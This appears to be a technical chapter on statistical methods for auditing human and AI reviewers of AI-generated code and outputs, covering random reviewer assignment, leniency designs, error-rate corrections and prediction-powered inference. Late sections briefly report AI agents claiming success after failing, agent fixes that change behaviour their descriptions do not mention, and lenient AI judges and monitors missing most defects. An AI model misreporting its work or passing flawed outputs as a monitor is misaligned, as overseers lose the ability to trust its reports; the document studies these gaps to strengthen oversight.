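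## Using random assignment to separate strict reviewers from difficult work

A severity estimate is reliable only if each reviewer got a typical sample of the work, and you can't confirm that from an ordinary log. A company can meet this condition by having a program pick each change's reviewer at random from everyone able to review it. Over many changes, each reviewer then gets about the same mixture of good and bad work. If one reviewer approves 80% and another 60%, the 20-point gap is due to differences between the reviewers, plus chance. With 200 changes each, the standard error of that gap is about 4.5 points.

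Randomly assigning reviewers also gives every model the same mix of reviewers on average, but it doesn't give the models the same tasks. For a fair comparison, the company must also assign tasks to models at random or adjust for difficulty that it recorded beforehand.

### Random suggestions

Some companies already pick reviewers partly by chance. GitLab's *Getting your merge request reviewed, approved, and merged* describes a "reviewer roulette" for the company's own code, in which a bot randomly picks a reviewer and a maintainer for each area of the code that a change seems to touch. According to GitLab (2019), authors previously gave their work to the same people out of habit.

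The bot only recommends reviewers. GitLab's *Distribution Team Merge Request Handling* tells authors in one team to assign the suggested person, but when no suggestion appears, reviewers choose from a dashboard. If authors elsewhere ignore the bot when a change is delicate, the actual reviewers are no longer random, but the suggestions still are, so an analyst can group changes by suggested reviewer, regardless of who did the review. This is possible only if the log stores the suggestion. The gap between the groups will usually be smaller than the real difference in leniency, but it won't reflect differences in the work.

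In trials at Meta, Rigby and colleagues randomly assigned engineers or diffs to an old or a new reviewer recommender. A difference in approval rates between the two groups would reflect the recommenders, but it would not show which reviewers are strict, because neither recommender matches reviewers to diffs at random.

### Pools, periods and balance checks

Economists use random or nearly random assignment to study judges, doctors and patent examiners. In *Leniency Designs*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár (2026) explain the method using 32,514 first patent applications by US startups. Examiners approved 65% of them.

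The US Patent Office first sorts applications by technology into groups of specialist examiners, called art units. Within an art unit, the choice of examiner has little to do with the application. Many units assign applications by the last digit of the serial number, and others give each one to the first examiner who is free. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues therefore compare examiners only within the same art unit and year. Otherwise, an examiner who worked in a field with many weak applications, or mainly in years with many of them, would look strict.

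For code, a pool could be everyone who can review payment code in a given month. Suppose a payments reviewer approves 65% of submissions when their pool's average is 55%, and a web-page reviewer approves 75% when their pool's average is 80%. The payments reviewer is 10 points more lenient than their pool's average, and the web-page reviewer is 5 points stricter. These figures don't show which of the two is more lenient overall, because the pools get different work.

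A balance check tests whether assignment was random. If it was, lenient and strict examiners should get similar applications, so an examiner's leniency should not predict any characteristic of an application that was fixed before assignment. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues checked eight characteristics, including earlier venture-capital funding, and found a statistically significant imbalance in only one, a patent class. With eight independent checks at the 5% level, chance alone would produce at least one such result about a third of the time.

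The check was weakest for application quality. The best available measure, whether the European Patent Office had approved the same invention, was recorded for only 3,287 applications. The estimated imbalance was 0.013, but its 95% interval runs from about −0.40 to 0.43, so the true imbalance could be larger than most of the effects in the study. The stronger evidence for random assignment is therefore how the office in the study assigns applications. A company checking its own random assignment of reviewers could compare task type, size, test results and model version, as long as it recorded them before assigning the reviewer.

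### The leniency design

Startups that receive a patent later file more patents, but they may have better scientists and might have filed more anyway. The leniency design uses differences in how readily examiners grant patents to separate the effect of the patent from the quality of the startup.

Suppose a coin flip sends each application to a soft examiner, who grants 70%, or a tough one, who grants 50%. Startups assigned to the soft examiner later file 2.6 patents on average, and the others file 2.4. The two groups of startups are alike, so the extra 0.2 patents per startup must come from the extra 20% of applications granted:

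effect of a grant = (2.6 − 2.4) / (0.70 − 0.50) = 1 further patent

Statisticians call the examiner's leniency an instrument, because it changes the decision but has no other connection with the outcome. The result applies only to startups whose patent depends on which examiner they get, not to those that would be approved or rejected either way.

In a study with hundreds of examiners, using an examiner's approval rate to measure the leniency each application faced brings bias back, because the rate includes the decision on that application. Suppose every examiner is equally lenient, with a 60% chance of approving any application, and each handles five. For an approved application, the examiner's expected rate is (1 + 4 × 0.6)/5 = 68%. For a rejected one, it is (0 + 4 × 0.6)/5 = 48%. Approved applications therefore seem to have gone to more lenient examiners, even though the examiners don't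 differ. Stronger applications are approved more often, so the measured leniency partly reflects the application's strength.

The remaining bias is roughly the bias of the simple comparison divided by F, which measures how much examiners differ compared with what chance would produce. When examiners don't differ, F is about 1 and the whole bias remains, while an F of 5 leaves about a fifth of it.

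Leave-one-out leniency avoids this by using only the examiner's other four applications, which gives an expected rate of 60% in both cases. But bias returns if the analyst then subtracts the pool's average, which still includes the application. In a pool of four such examiners with 20 applications in total, approving an application instead of rejecting it raises the pool's average by 1/20, or 5 points. Approved applications therefore seem to have gone to slightly stricter examiners, which reverses the direction of the original bias.

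The unbiased jackknife instrumental variables estimator (UJIVE) leaves an application's own result out of both steps of the calculation. It first adjusts the examiner assignments for pool and period, then uses all the other applications to estimate how lenient the examiner is relative to the pool. If one person reviews everything that arrives in a shift, whole shifts are randomly assigned, so the estimator has to leave out the application's whole shift.

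In the patent data, startups whose first application succeeded were 23.4 percentage points more likely to apply again than those whose application failed. The method that includes each application in its examiner's rate gave almost the same estimate, 23.2 points, with a standard error of 1.6. UJIVE gave 17.3 points with a standard error of 5.5. The smaller standard error is misleading because including each application in its examiner's rate both biases the estimate and makes it look more precise than it is. UJIVE's confidence interval, about 6.5 to 28 points, includes the 23.4-point difference from the simple comparison, so these data don't show that the simple comparison was wrong.

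### What a lenient reviewer adds

For approvals, the same calculation measures the quality of outputs that only a lenient reviewer would accept. Suppose a company randomly assigns comparable outputs to Nora and Karl. Nora merges 80% and Karl merges 60%. For every 100 outputs assigned to each of them, 12 of Nora's and 5 of Karl's later cause a defect. Outputs that nobody merges can't cause one. The share of defective outputs among Nora's extra merges is

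(12 − 5) / (80 − 60) = 7/20 = 35%

| Per 100 assigned outputs | Number | Defective | Share defective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both would merge | 60 | 5 | 8.3% |
| Only Nora would merge | 20 | 7 | 35% |
| Neither would merge | 20 | unknown | unknown |

Of the outputs Nora merged, 15% are defective, compared with 8.3% of those Karl merged. The 15% figure understates the defect rate among Nora's extra merges, because Karl would also have merged three-quarters of the outputs she did. If Karl became as lenient as Nora, about a third of the outputs he newly accepted would be defective.

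The log doesn't show which of Nora's 80 merges are the extra ones, but the same calculation can describe them as a group. Suppose Nora merges 32 long changes per 100 outputs assigned to her, and Karl merges 18 per 100 assigned to him. Then 14 of the 20 extra merges, or 70%, are long, compared with 30% of the outputs that both would merge. This suggests that Nora is lenient mainly towards long changes.

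Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues describe marginal patents in the same way. The European Patent Office approved 37% of the applications with a recorded decision there, but only an estimated 20% of those whose US result depended on which examiner reviewed them. The difference could be due to chance, though its direction is what one would expect if borderline applications are weaker.

Such estimates need a lot of data. With 1,000 outputs per reviewer, the 95% interval around Nora's 35% runs from about 22% to 48%, but with 100 it would run from below zero to about 76%.

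### How code review breaks the assumptions

The 35% is correct only if assignment is random, the reviewer affects later defects only through the decision to merge, and Nora would merge everything that Karl would. A company can enforce random assignment, but the other two assumptions are often false in code review.

Reviewers also improve code. Suppose Karl repairs faults before merging and Nora doesn't. Of the 60 outputs that both would merge, 5 cause defects after Karl's review and 8 after Nora's. Nora's 20 extra merges therefore account for only 4 of her 12 defects, so 20% of them are defective. Subtracting Karl's 5 defects from Nora's 12 would attribute 7 to the extra merges and overstate that share as 35%.

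A developer can avoid much of this problem by counting an approval only when the reviewer merges the output unchanged, and counting defects only in those outputs. An output that Karl repairs then counts as not approved. The result describes the outputs that only the more lenient reviewer would accept unchanged. This is also more useful for training, because the model didn't make the repairs.

Reviewers can affect outcomes in other ways, such as by delaying a change. In the patent example, a slow decision might itself discourage a startup from filing again. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest running the same estimator with review time as the outcome, to see whether lenient examiners are also faster. For code, a developer could use the number of edits after assignment as the outcome.

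Economists call the assumption about Nora and Karl *monotonicity*. It means, in effect, that all reviewers rank outputs in the same order and differ only in their threshold for approval. The assumption fails if one reviewer is strict on security and lax on style while a colleague has the opposite priorities, because each would merge some outputs that the other would reject. Differences in skill have a similar effect. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite a study of radiologists in which skill accounted for about 40% of the variation in leniency.

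A rubber-stamper also violates monotonicity. Suppose 15 of every 100 outputs are defective, and Nora approves 80% of everything without looking. On average she merges 12 defective outputs, so the log shows the same figures as before. But she now rejects 12 of the 60 outputs that Karl would merge, including 1 defective one, and merges 32 of the 40 that he would reject, including 8 defective ones. Of the outputs that only Nora would merge, 8/32 or 25% are defective, but the formula still gives

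(8 − 1) / (32 − 12) = 35%

With many reviewers, a weaker condition than strict monotonicity is enough for the estimate to be a meaningful average. For each output, the reviewers who would merge it must be more lenient on average than those who wouldn't. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues also cite research on panels of judges deciding the same case, which found that the judges often disagreed in ways that violate strict monotonicity, but not enough to bias the estimates much. This is only modestly reassuring for approval logs, because judges on a panel presumably pay more attention than someone clicking through permission prompts.

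Some violations produce impossible results. If Nora's merges had caused 4 defects per 100 assigned outputs and Karl's had caused 5, the estimated share of defective outputs would be −5%, so at least one assumption would have to be false, unless chance explained the difference. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues propose a test based on this idea, but expect it to detect only gross violations. The test would not catch the rubber-stamper, whose 35% is plausible.

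### A test on bail decisions

*A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design* (Coulibaly, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) presents a test that uses all the information in the data about whether the design's assumptions hold. In the merge example, Nora merges 68 sound and 12 defective outputs per 100, while Karl merges 55 and 5. If Nora would merge everything Karl would, and neither of them changes the code, both of her numbers must be at least as high as his. If a more lenient reviewer merged more outputs in total but fewer sound ones, the assumptions would fail the test. The full test compares reviewers across the whole range of leniency and also checks the outputs they did not merge.

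Coulibaly and colleagues applied the test to 331,971 criminal cases from Philadelphia, in which eight magistrates set bail. Stevenson had earlier used the same data to estimate, from differences between the magistrates, that detention before trial raises the chance of conviction by 13%. The test rejected the assumptions for robbery (p = 0.033), drug sales (p = 0.005) and drug possession (p below 0.001), but not for assault (p = 0.913). An older test did not reject them for any of the four at the 5% level.

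The rejection for robbery is the weakest of the three and would not remain significant after a standard correction for testing four categories, though the two drug results would. Coulibaly and colleagues assume that assignment was random, so they interpret the rejections to mean that the magistrates either influenced convictions in some other way or ranked defendants in the same category differently.

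The test did not reject the assumptions for all crimes together (p = 0.821). But assumptions that hold for all cases also hold within each category, so the pooled test probably missed real violations. A company should therefore test each kind of work separately, such as security changes and style fixes. Passing would not prove that the assumptions hold, because some violations cannot be detected from the data.

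Coulibaly and colleagues conclude that the usual estimates are unreliable in the three categories that failed. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues would be slower to discard them, because strict monotonicity can fail without causing much bias. The p-values measure how clearly the data conflict with the assumptions, but not how far the estimates are from the truth.

### Combining logs, an experiment and replayed outputs

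A leniency design needs random assignment throughout the log. When users choose their own models, a company may be able to randomize only a small part. Jin and Syrgkanis consider how to combine such an experiment with a large ordinary log and with outputs that the company generates by rerunning the models. Their causal graph has five variables:

- **X** is the recorded context, such as the prompt and files.
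- **U** is everything about the user that the log doesn't record, such as a taste for brevity.
- **A** is the model.
- **M** is the model's output.
- **Y** is the score that the output receives.

The log is biased because U affects both the model (A) and the score (Y). The model affects the score only through its output (M), so the path is A → M → Y, and U has no direct effect on the output. X can affect all the other variables.

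In the experiment, chance picks the model, so users who like brevity are no more likely than others to get the concise model. The average score of a given output in the experiment, r\*(x, m), therefore reflects a fair mixture of users. Rerunning a model shows how often it produces each output. The theorem combines the two:

value of model *a* in context *x* = average of r\*(x, M) over the outputs M that the model produces when rerun

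Suppose short summaries average a score of 0.8 in the experiment and long ones average 0.6. If one model writes short summaries in 70% of reruns, its value is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.74. A model that writes them in 40% of reruns has a value of 0.68. In the log, people who like brevity choose the concise model and so score most of the short summaries, which might raise their average to 0.9. Comparing only short summaries with one another doesn't remove this bias.

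The theorem covers only models included in the experiment. Because the experiment assigns those models at random, a plain average of each one's scores would also be unbiased, although Jin and Syrgkanis present both the experiment and the reruns as necessary. The practical advantage of rerunning is that a score for one output also provides information about every other model that produces similar outputs.

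The theorem also requires that the reruns match how the models behave in real use and produce only kinds of output that people scored in the experiment. People must score outputs the same way in the experiment as elsewhere, and the experiment's tasks must be typical. The theorem assumes that U doesn't affect the output, which limits it to a single exchange. This assumption fails for many coding agents, because a demanding user corrects the agent along the way and so changes what it produces.

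The log can still reduce random error. Jin and Syrgkanis compared six ways of using it in 48 variations of their test on news summaries. The last column shows how much more quality each method lost, on average, than the best method in the same setting.

| Method | Role of the log | Average rank | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVCI | Pooled with the experiment, which sets the log's weight | 2.04 | 4.8% |
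| OBS-Only | The only source of scores | 2.83 | 7.9% |
| EXP-Only | None | 2.90 | 8.8% |
| Grounded | Provides a first prediction, which the experiment corrects | 3.21 | 7.9% |
| CVCI-Residual | Provides a first prediction and helps to fit the correction | 4.40 | 24.0% |
| Representation-EXP | Determines which features of the output to use | 5.62 | 77.6% |

The ranking depended on what the score measured. When Jin and Syrgkanis made the scores nearly pass-or-fail, EXP-Only had a lower average loss (0.0376) than CVCI (0.0423). Approvals are also pass-or-fail, so pooling may not help with them.

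In a second test, on fixes for real software bugs, Representation-EXP did slightly better than the best log-based methods when the score depended on properties such as the size of the fix. It did much worse when the score depended mostly on whether the bug was gone, because its features hardly predicted that. The biased log in this test was also artificial. Jin and Syrgkanis advise confirming any choice of model with a live randomized trial.

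Their method deals with users who choose a model, whereas routing determines who reviews the output. A small randomized sample can help with both problems, but randomizing only the model doesn't remove the effect of routing. In the earlier example of the double tax charge, page fixes are approved more often than the better library fixes (81% against 73%) because L, who is lenient, owns the page and S, who is strict, owns the library. A model that always fixes the page will therefore get more approvals than one that always fixes the library, even if tasks are randomly assigned to the models. The experiment would correctly measure which model gets more approvals under the company's routing, but that model would be the worse one.

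If the company also picks the reviewer at random, L and S each review half of the page fixes and half of the library fixes. The page fixes then get 66.5% approval and the library fixes 82.25%, which puts the better model first. The gap is still about 16 points instead of the true 30, because random assignment doesn't make either reviewer better at telling good fixes from bad ones.

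## Blinded re-review and gold audits

To find out how often reviewers approve bad outputs and reject good ones, somebody has to judge the outputs again. In a blinded re-review, that person knows neither the first decision nor where the output came from. In a gold audit, auditors treat a second judgment as correct and check the logged approvals against it.

### The steps of an audit

Suppose the lenient reviewer L has reviewed 1,000 outputs from model A and approved 810 of them. To audit L, the company takes these steps:

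1. It decides what "good" means before anyone looks, for example that a change fixes the bug and breaks nothing else.
2. It picks 100 outputs at random from the 810 that L approved, and 100 from the 190 that L rejected.
3. It restores each output to the version L saw, and removes the decision, the comments and the name of the model.
4. It shuffles the 200 outputs and has at least two people judge each one separately, with a senior colleague to settle disagreements.
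5. It scales the results up to the whole log and calculates L's true-approval rate T and false-approval rate F.

Restoring the version the first reviewer saw matters because people often repair a change during review. The first decision also has to be hidden, because it can sway the second reviewer. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of AI systems that recommend products, used human labels to check an AI judge, but the labelling form displayed the judge's verdict. The paper acknowledges that this pulls people towards agreeing with the judge.

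Knowing the source can also affect the judgment. *Merged, Not Measured* describes a case in the open-source project crewAI, where the coding agent Devin proposed deleting two lines of code. Nobody approved the change, and Devin closed it for inactivity after eight days. Four weeks later a developer proposed the same deletion, another contributor approved it within seven minutes, and the developer merged it. One case can't show that the agent's name made the difference, but the name might influence an auditor too. Removing it may not be enough, because agents have recognisable habits. In the same study, the median description was 39 words for Codex and 393 for Copilot.

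Suppose the audit of L gives these results:

| | Audited | Judged good | Judged bad | Good, scaled up | Bad, scaled up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved by L | 100 of 810 | 70 | 30 | 567 | 243 |
| Rejected by L | 100 of 190 | 16 | 84 | 30 | 160 |

L approved 567 of about 597 good outputs, so T is 95%. L also approved 243 of about 403 bad outputs, so F is 60%. Without the scaling, L would seem to have approved 70 of 86 good outputs (81%) and 30 of 114 bad ones (26%), and would look like a fairly strict reviewer.

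### Why approved outputs are not enough

A company might audit only the approved outputs, since those are the ones it uses. It would learn that 70% of them are good, but not how many good outputs L rejected. Without that number it can't calculate T or F.

If all 190 rejected outputs were bad, T would be 100% and F would be 56%. If all 190 were good, T would be 75% and F would be 100%. L's discrimination could therefore be anywhere from −0.25 to 0.44, so the company couldn't tell whether L's decisions were better than chance. Counting later bugs has the same limitation, because rejected code never runs in the live product.

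### Correcting the approval rate

Once the developer knows T and F, they can work backwards from the approval rate to the quality of the outputs. Solving the earlier formula P = gT + (1 − g)F for g, the share of good outputs, gives

g = (P − F) / (T − F)

True quality is the approval rate minus the false-approval rate, divided by discrimination. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and call it the Rogan–Gladen estimator. It recovers the right answer in all four cases of the two-reviewer example:

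| | Approval rate | Calculation | Estimated quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| L on model A | 81% | (81 − 60) / 0.35 | 60% |
| L on model B | 84.5% | (84.5 − 60) / 0.35 | 70% |
| S on model A | 52% | (52 − 10) / 0.70 | 60% |
| S on model B | 59% | (59 − 10) / 0.70 | 70% |

The developer has to use the error rates of the people who actually reviewed each model. With uneven routing, the logged approval rates were 75.2% for A and 64.1% for B. Suppose the developer corrects both with the simple average of the two reviewers' rates, a T of 87.5% and an F of 35%. A's estimated quality is then 77% and B's is 55%, which almost doubles the worse model's lead, from 11 points to 21. With the rates for each model's own mixture of reviewers (a T of 92% and an F of 50% for A, and a T of 83% and an F of 20% for B), the formula again gives 60% for A and 70% for B.

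Fiedler simulated the same problem with AI judges, in a comparison where the second model was truly 5 points better. When the judge's discrimination was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, correcting both with one set of error rates gave a worse estimate of the gap than the raw grades did. He recommends estimating discrimination separately for each model and checking that the two values are similar before sharing error rates. A small audit can easily miss a difference in discrimination, so an interval for that difference that includes zero doesn't prove that sharing is safe.

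Low discrimination can make estimates inaccurate even with only one model. The formula divides by T − F, so a small difference between them greatly magnifies any error in the audit. The table shows how the estimate for model A, whose true quality is 60%, changes if the audit overestimates F by 2 points.

| Reviewer | Discrimination | Approval of A | Estimate with F 2 points too high |
|---|---|---|---|
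| S | 0.70 | 52% | 59% |
| L | 0.35 | 81% | 58% |
| Approves 95% of good and 90% of bad outputs | 0.05 | 93% | 33% |
| Approves 95% of everything | 0 | 95% | meaningless |

For the third reviewer, an error of 4 points would give an estimate of −100%. For a rubber-stamper, the correct values give 0/0.

The correction has also produced impossible results in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* applied it to a film catalogue for which people had found only three recommendations outside the catalogue, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. The correction was much safer in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), where GPT-5.4 judged whether points from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. It classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs correctly, a discrimination of 0.84. That study set any negative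 estimate to zero and calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole papers, because pairs from the same paper are related. An auditor of approvals could likewise resample whole repositories or reviewers.

### How many outputs to audit

To estimate a false-approval rate F to within *d*, with 95% confidence, the auditor needs about

n = 1.96² · F(1 − F) / d²

bad outputs. If F is around 30% and the auditor wants to be within 10 points, n = 3.84 × 0.21 / 0.01, or about 81. Being within 5 points takes about 323.

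To find 81 bad outputs, the auditor has to judge about 200 randomly chosen ones if 40% of the work is bad, 810 if 10% is bad, and 8,100 if 1% is bad. The auditor has to do this for each reviewer, which is too much work for a company with hundreds of them. The company could instead audit only the few reviewers who supply most of the approvals, or estimate one rate for a whole group and use shrinkage to pull each reviewer's result towards it.

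Oversampling rejected outputs in an audit often helps, because bad outputs are more common among them. For L, auditing 100 approved and 100 rejected outputs estimates F with a standard error of 3.8 points, compared with 5.5 points for 200 outputs picked at random from the whole log.

### Combining a small audit with a large log

Prediction-powered inference combines the accuracy of a small audit, such as one of 200 outputs, with the precision of a large but biased log, such as one of 10,000 approvals. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced the method for cases where a model predicts many outcomes and people have checked only a few. The analyst uses the checked cases to estimate how far off the predictions are on average, then subtracts that error from the result for the full set.

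A logged approval can serve as the prediction. Suppose reviewer L has approved 81% of 10,000 outputs from model A, and the company audits a random sample of 200 from the 10,000. L approved 82% of the sample, but the auditors judge 61% of it good. L's approval rate overstated quality by 21 points in the sample, so the estimate for the whole log is 81% − 21 points = 60%.

A more general version includes a weight λ:

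quality = share good in the audit + λ · (approval rate in the log − approval rate in the audit)

The developer ignores the log when λ = 0 and uses the simple subtraction above when λ = 1. The method doesn't need T or F. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the predictions are biased, so the developer can choose the λ that gives the smallest random error.

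Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared this method with the error-rate correction. They proved that the simple version (λ = 1) has a smaller random error than the correction in large samples, and that the tuned version is as precise as their own best method for yes/no labels. Their formulas give these standard errors for model A, in percentage points, with 10,000 logged decisions and 200 audited outputs:

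| Reviewer | Audit alone | Error-rate correction | λ = 1 | Best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 3.5 | 3.7 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| L | 3.5 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| Approves 95% of good and 90% of bad outputs | 3.5 | 36 | 3.8 | 3.5 |

For all three reviewers, the error-rate correction is less precise than counting the good outputs in the audit and ignoring the log. The correction uses the audit only to estimate T and F, then divides by their difference. The tuned method is no less precise than the audit count for these reviewers, but a lenient reviewer's approvals don't improve its precision much.

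*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that the number of gold labels needed falls by a fraction of about R², the squared correlation between the reviewer's labels and the gold ones. For S's approvals, R² is 0.47, so they replace almost half of the audit. For L's it is 0.19, and for the third reviewer's it is below 0.01. The developer also has to estimate the best λ from the audit, which adds error. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) proved in *No Free Lunch* that the tuned method beats the audit alone only if the correlation exceeds a threshold that depends on the number of gold labels. With a small audit and an inattentive reviewer, the developer may do better to ignore the log.

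Prediction-powered inference assumes the audited outputs are a random sample of the log. If the company audits mainly outputs that drew complaints, it will subtract too much. It can sample more rejections, as in the audit of L, as long as it scales the results for approvals and rejections back up to their numbers in the log.

A developer who has not audited a particular period or model can still use the error-rate correction by taking T and F from an earlier audit. This is risky if the reviewer's error rates have since changed. In the habituation example, applying the reviewer's spring error rates to the autumn approval rate gives (81.5 − 20)/0.70, or 88% good outputs, when the true figure is 70%.

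### METR's study of maintainers

In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, published a blinded review of AI-written code. It used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with automated tests for checking AI systems' solutions. METR wanted to know whether the people who maintain the software would accept the solutions that pass.

METR hired four maintainers from three of the projects: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes for 95 of the problems and decided whether to accept each one or request revisions. The changes came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, but METR didn't tell the maintainers where a change came from.

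METR also measured the noise in the maintainers' own judgments by mixing in 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers accepted about 68% of them (roughly 32). If all 47 were good, 68% is an estimate of the maintainers' true-approval rate.

METR's headline result is that the maintainers' acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points below the test pass rate (standard error 2.7). That figure is correct only after dividing the acceptance rate by 68%, as METR did. The raw gap was 34.9 points. Together, the two gaps imply that about 58% of the AI attempts passed the tests and that the maintainers accepted about 23%. Dividing 23% by 68% gives 34%, which is 24 points below 58%.

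Dividing by 68% is the same as using the error-rate correction with a false-approval rate of zero. METR had no set of known bad changes, so it couldn't measure that rate. The maintainers accepted about 39% of the changes that passed the tests, and METR's adjustment raises this to 58%. If the maintainers accepted 20% of bad changes, the corrected figure would be (39 − 20)/(68 − 20), or about 40%. The adjustment could therefore make the AI changes look better than they were.

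The 68% is based on 47 changes, so its 95% interval runs from about 55% to 81%. METR didn't include this uncertainty in its error bars. At those two extremes, the gap would be 16 or 30 points instead of 24, so the conclusion that passing the tests overstates acceptance is fairly secure.

On a second look, maintainers rejected about a third of the human changes, each of which had one logged approval. The first decision may have been lenient, the second may have been harsh, or the project's standards may have risen. On average, the maintainers rated the human changes as 90% of the way to being acceptable, which suggests that many of the disagreements were over minor fixes. The review conditions also differed from ordinary work. The maintainers couldn't run the usual automated checks, METR told them the changes had passed tests, and they may have recognised some of the human changes.

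METR assumed that the maintainers would have rejected every attempt that failed the tests. It checked this on 31 failed attempts at 27 problems and found one problem for which the tests had rejected a valid solution. An audit of approved outputs alone would not include this small sample of rejections.

### Acceptance and performance in *Merged, Not Measured*

A re-review replaces one opinion with another, but for some outputs an auditor can check the facts. *Merged, Not Measured* did this for changes meant to make software faster. From 71,677 agentic pull requests, it selected 1,262 such fixes, which six coding agents had submitted to 582 repositories. Of the 1,105 that were merged or closed, 57% were merged, and 61% of the rejections had no stated reason.

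The researchers compared merged and rejected fixes on what each one did, such as the type of inefficiency it addressed, whether it changed tests, and whether its description reported a measurement. None of these clearly predicted a merge. The repository's past treatment of agents did:

| Share of earlier agentic pull requests that the repository had merged | Fixes | Merged |
|---|---|---|
| 40% or less | 165 | 33% |
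| Between 40% and about 90% | 521 | 57% |
| Above about 90% | 255 | 84% |

Merge rates varied similarly with the agent's own record. Repositories that had already merged at least 20 pull requests from an agent merged 70% of its fixes, compared with 31% for repositories that had received pull requests from it before but merged none.

These figures don't prove that some repositories are lenient. An agent may do better work in a repository that suits it, and in many repositories the person who ran the agent also does the merging. Of 306 fixes that users merged from their own agents, they merged 209 within an hour, and 97% of those 209 had no written comment. The owner of one audio project took four minutes to merge a fix that was meant to store a calculation's result so that the program wouldn't repeat the calculation. The new code never stores the result, so the program still repeats it.

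The fix itself also made some difference. Deleted lines made up 26% of changed lines in merged fixes and 15% in rejected ones, and the difference remained within the same agent and the same repository. An AI judge that wasn't told the outcomes compared 40 pairs of fixes, each with one merged and one rejected fix from the same repository and agent, and preferred the merged fix in 33 pairs. Maintainers may therefore have responded to qualities that the researchers' categories missed, such as needless complexity. But the judge may have seen these public pull requests in training, and some merged fixes had already been improved in review.

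To find out whether the fixes worked, the researchers ran the software with and without them.

| | Rejected fixes | Merged fixes |
|---|---|---|
| How the researchers chose them | Description reports a measurement | Changes a test, and is easy to build and run in isolation |
| Number that ran | 23 of 30 | 30 |
| Measurement | 3 repetitions, usually on a task that an AI agent devised | 12 repetitions at each of three sizes |
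| Standard for success | At least half the claimed improvement | At least 5% faster, and consistent with any claimed number |
| Met the standard | 6 | 18 |
| Fell partly short | 4 | 3 |
| No clear gain, or failed | 13 | 9 |

If 60% of all 625 merged fixes and 26% of all 480 rejected ones worked, the maintainers' T would be 75% and their F would be 41%. The samples don't establish those rates, because neither was random and the two groups had to meet different standards. The sampled rejected fixes all made measured claims, which are easier to disprove than vague ones, while only 10 of the 30 merged fixes claimed a number. The merged sample also favours small, self-contained changes, whose gains can easily disappear in a larger program. The researchers draw no conclusion from the difference between the 18 of 30 merged fixes and the 6 of 23 rejected fixes that worked.

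The results still show that a merge is weak evidence that a fix works as described, since 9 of the 30 merged fixes brought no clear speedup or made the software slower. Speed is also only part of quality, and 14 of the 30 fixes changed the program's behavior in ways that their descriptions didn't mention. For example, one permission check began to give wrong answers on cases that its tests didn't cover. A company that used only measured speed as its gold standard would have counted some of these 14 fixes as good.

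### When the reference is wrong

Small errors in an audit's reference judgments matter most when bad outputs are rare. Suppose the auditors get 5% of their judgments wrong at random. If 40% of the outputs are bad, L's measured false-approval rate is 63%, close to the true 60%. If only 1% are bad, the measured rate is 89%, and L looks almost like a rubber-stamper. In that case, out of 10,000 outputs, the auditors wrongly call 495 good ones bad and correctly identify 95 bad ones, so most of the "bad" outputs that L approved were good. Before publishing a high false-approval rate for rare faults, an auditor should have someone recheck each output judged bad.

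Using several experts reduces this kind of error. For *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) built a reference set of 1,019 recordings of AI agents operating websites and apps. Three people judged each recording independently, and when they disagreed, two senior reviewers examined it together. The work took about 800 hours. When experts disagree because their standards differ, as may have happened with METR's maintainers, a senior reviewer's verdict settles the label without showing that the first reviewer was wrong. An auditor can report results separately for outputs the experts agreed on and outputs they disagreed on.

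Automated tests aren't conclusive either. OpenAI, discussing flaws in coding benchmarks, notes that tests from a pull request can be too strict because their author wrote them for one particular solution. They can also be too weak. In *Merged, Not Measured*, the tests that came with the merged fixes ran on the old code in 28 cases, and the old code passed in 17 of them.

#### Planted errors

An auditor who needs 81 bad outputs can make them instead of searching for them. Anthropic did this when it swapped a dangerous command into its testers' permission prompts. The auditor then knows the outputs are bad, but planted errors may be easier or harder to notice than real ones.

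Suppose L approves 30% of planted errors because they are fairly obvious, but 60% of natural ones. The correction for model A then gives (81 − 30)/(95 − 30), or 78% good outputs instead of 60%. If the planted errors were unusually subtle and L approved 70% of them, the estimate would be 44%. A reviewer who hears about the test may also become more careful for a while. Reusing real mistakes that reached users, in their original form, makes the test less artificial, but at least one reviewer missed each of them, so they are probably harder than average to spot.

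#### AI judges as auditors

An AI judge can re-review a whole log at low cost, but it may have the same weakness as the people it is checking. Sun and colleagues tested 27 AI judges on their recordings and found that they shared a lenient bias. The judges often accepted a claim of success from an agent that had failed, and made the opposite mistake far less often. On 284 hard recordings, most of which the human annotators had disagreed on, the average judge was right 52% of the time and the best less than 70%.

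*Catching One in Five* (2026) reports that a judge monitoring customer conversations with AI agents that carry out transactions caught only about a fifth of the kinds of defects that people found. If such a judge reports no defects, the company learns almost nothing about the true rate. If it reports defects in 10% of cases, the correction suggests a true rate of 29% to 56%. That range is rough because the correction requires the share of individual defects the judge caught, and the paper measured the share of kinds of defects.

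A lenient judge does the most damage when it misses the same faults as the reviewer. Suppose L approves 240 of 400 bad outputs, and an AI judge also passes 200 of those 240. The judge marks only the other 200 bad outputs as bad, and L approved 40 of those, so L's false-approval rate appears to be 20% instead of 60%.

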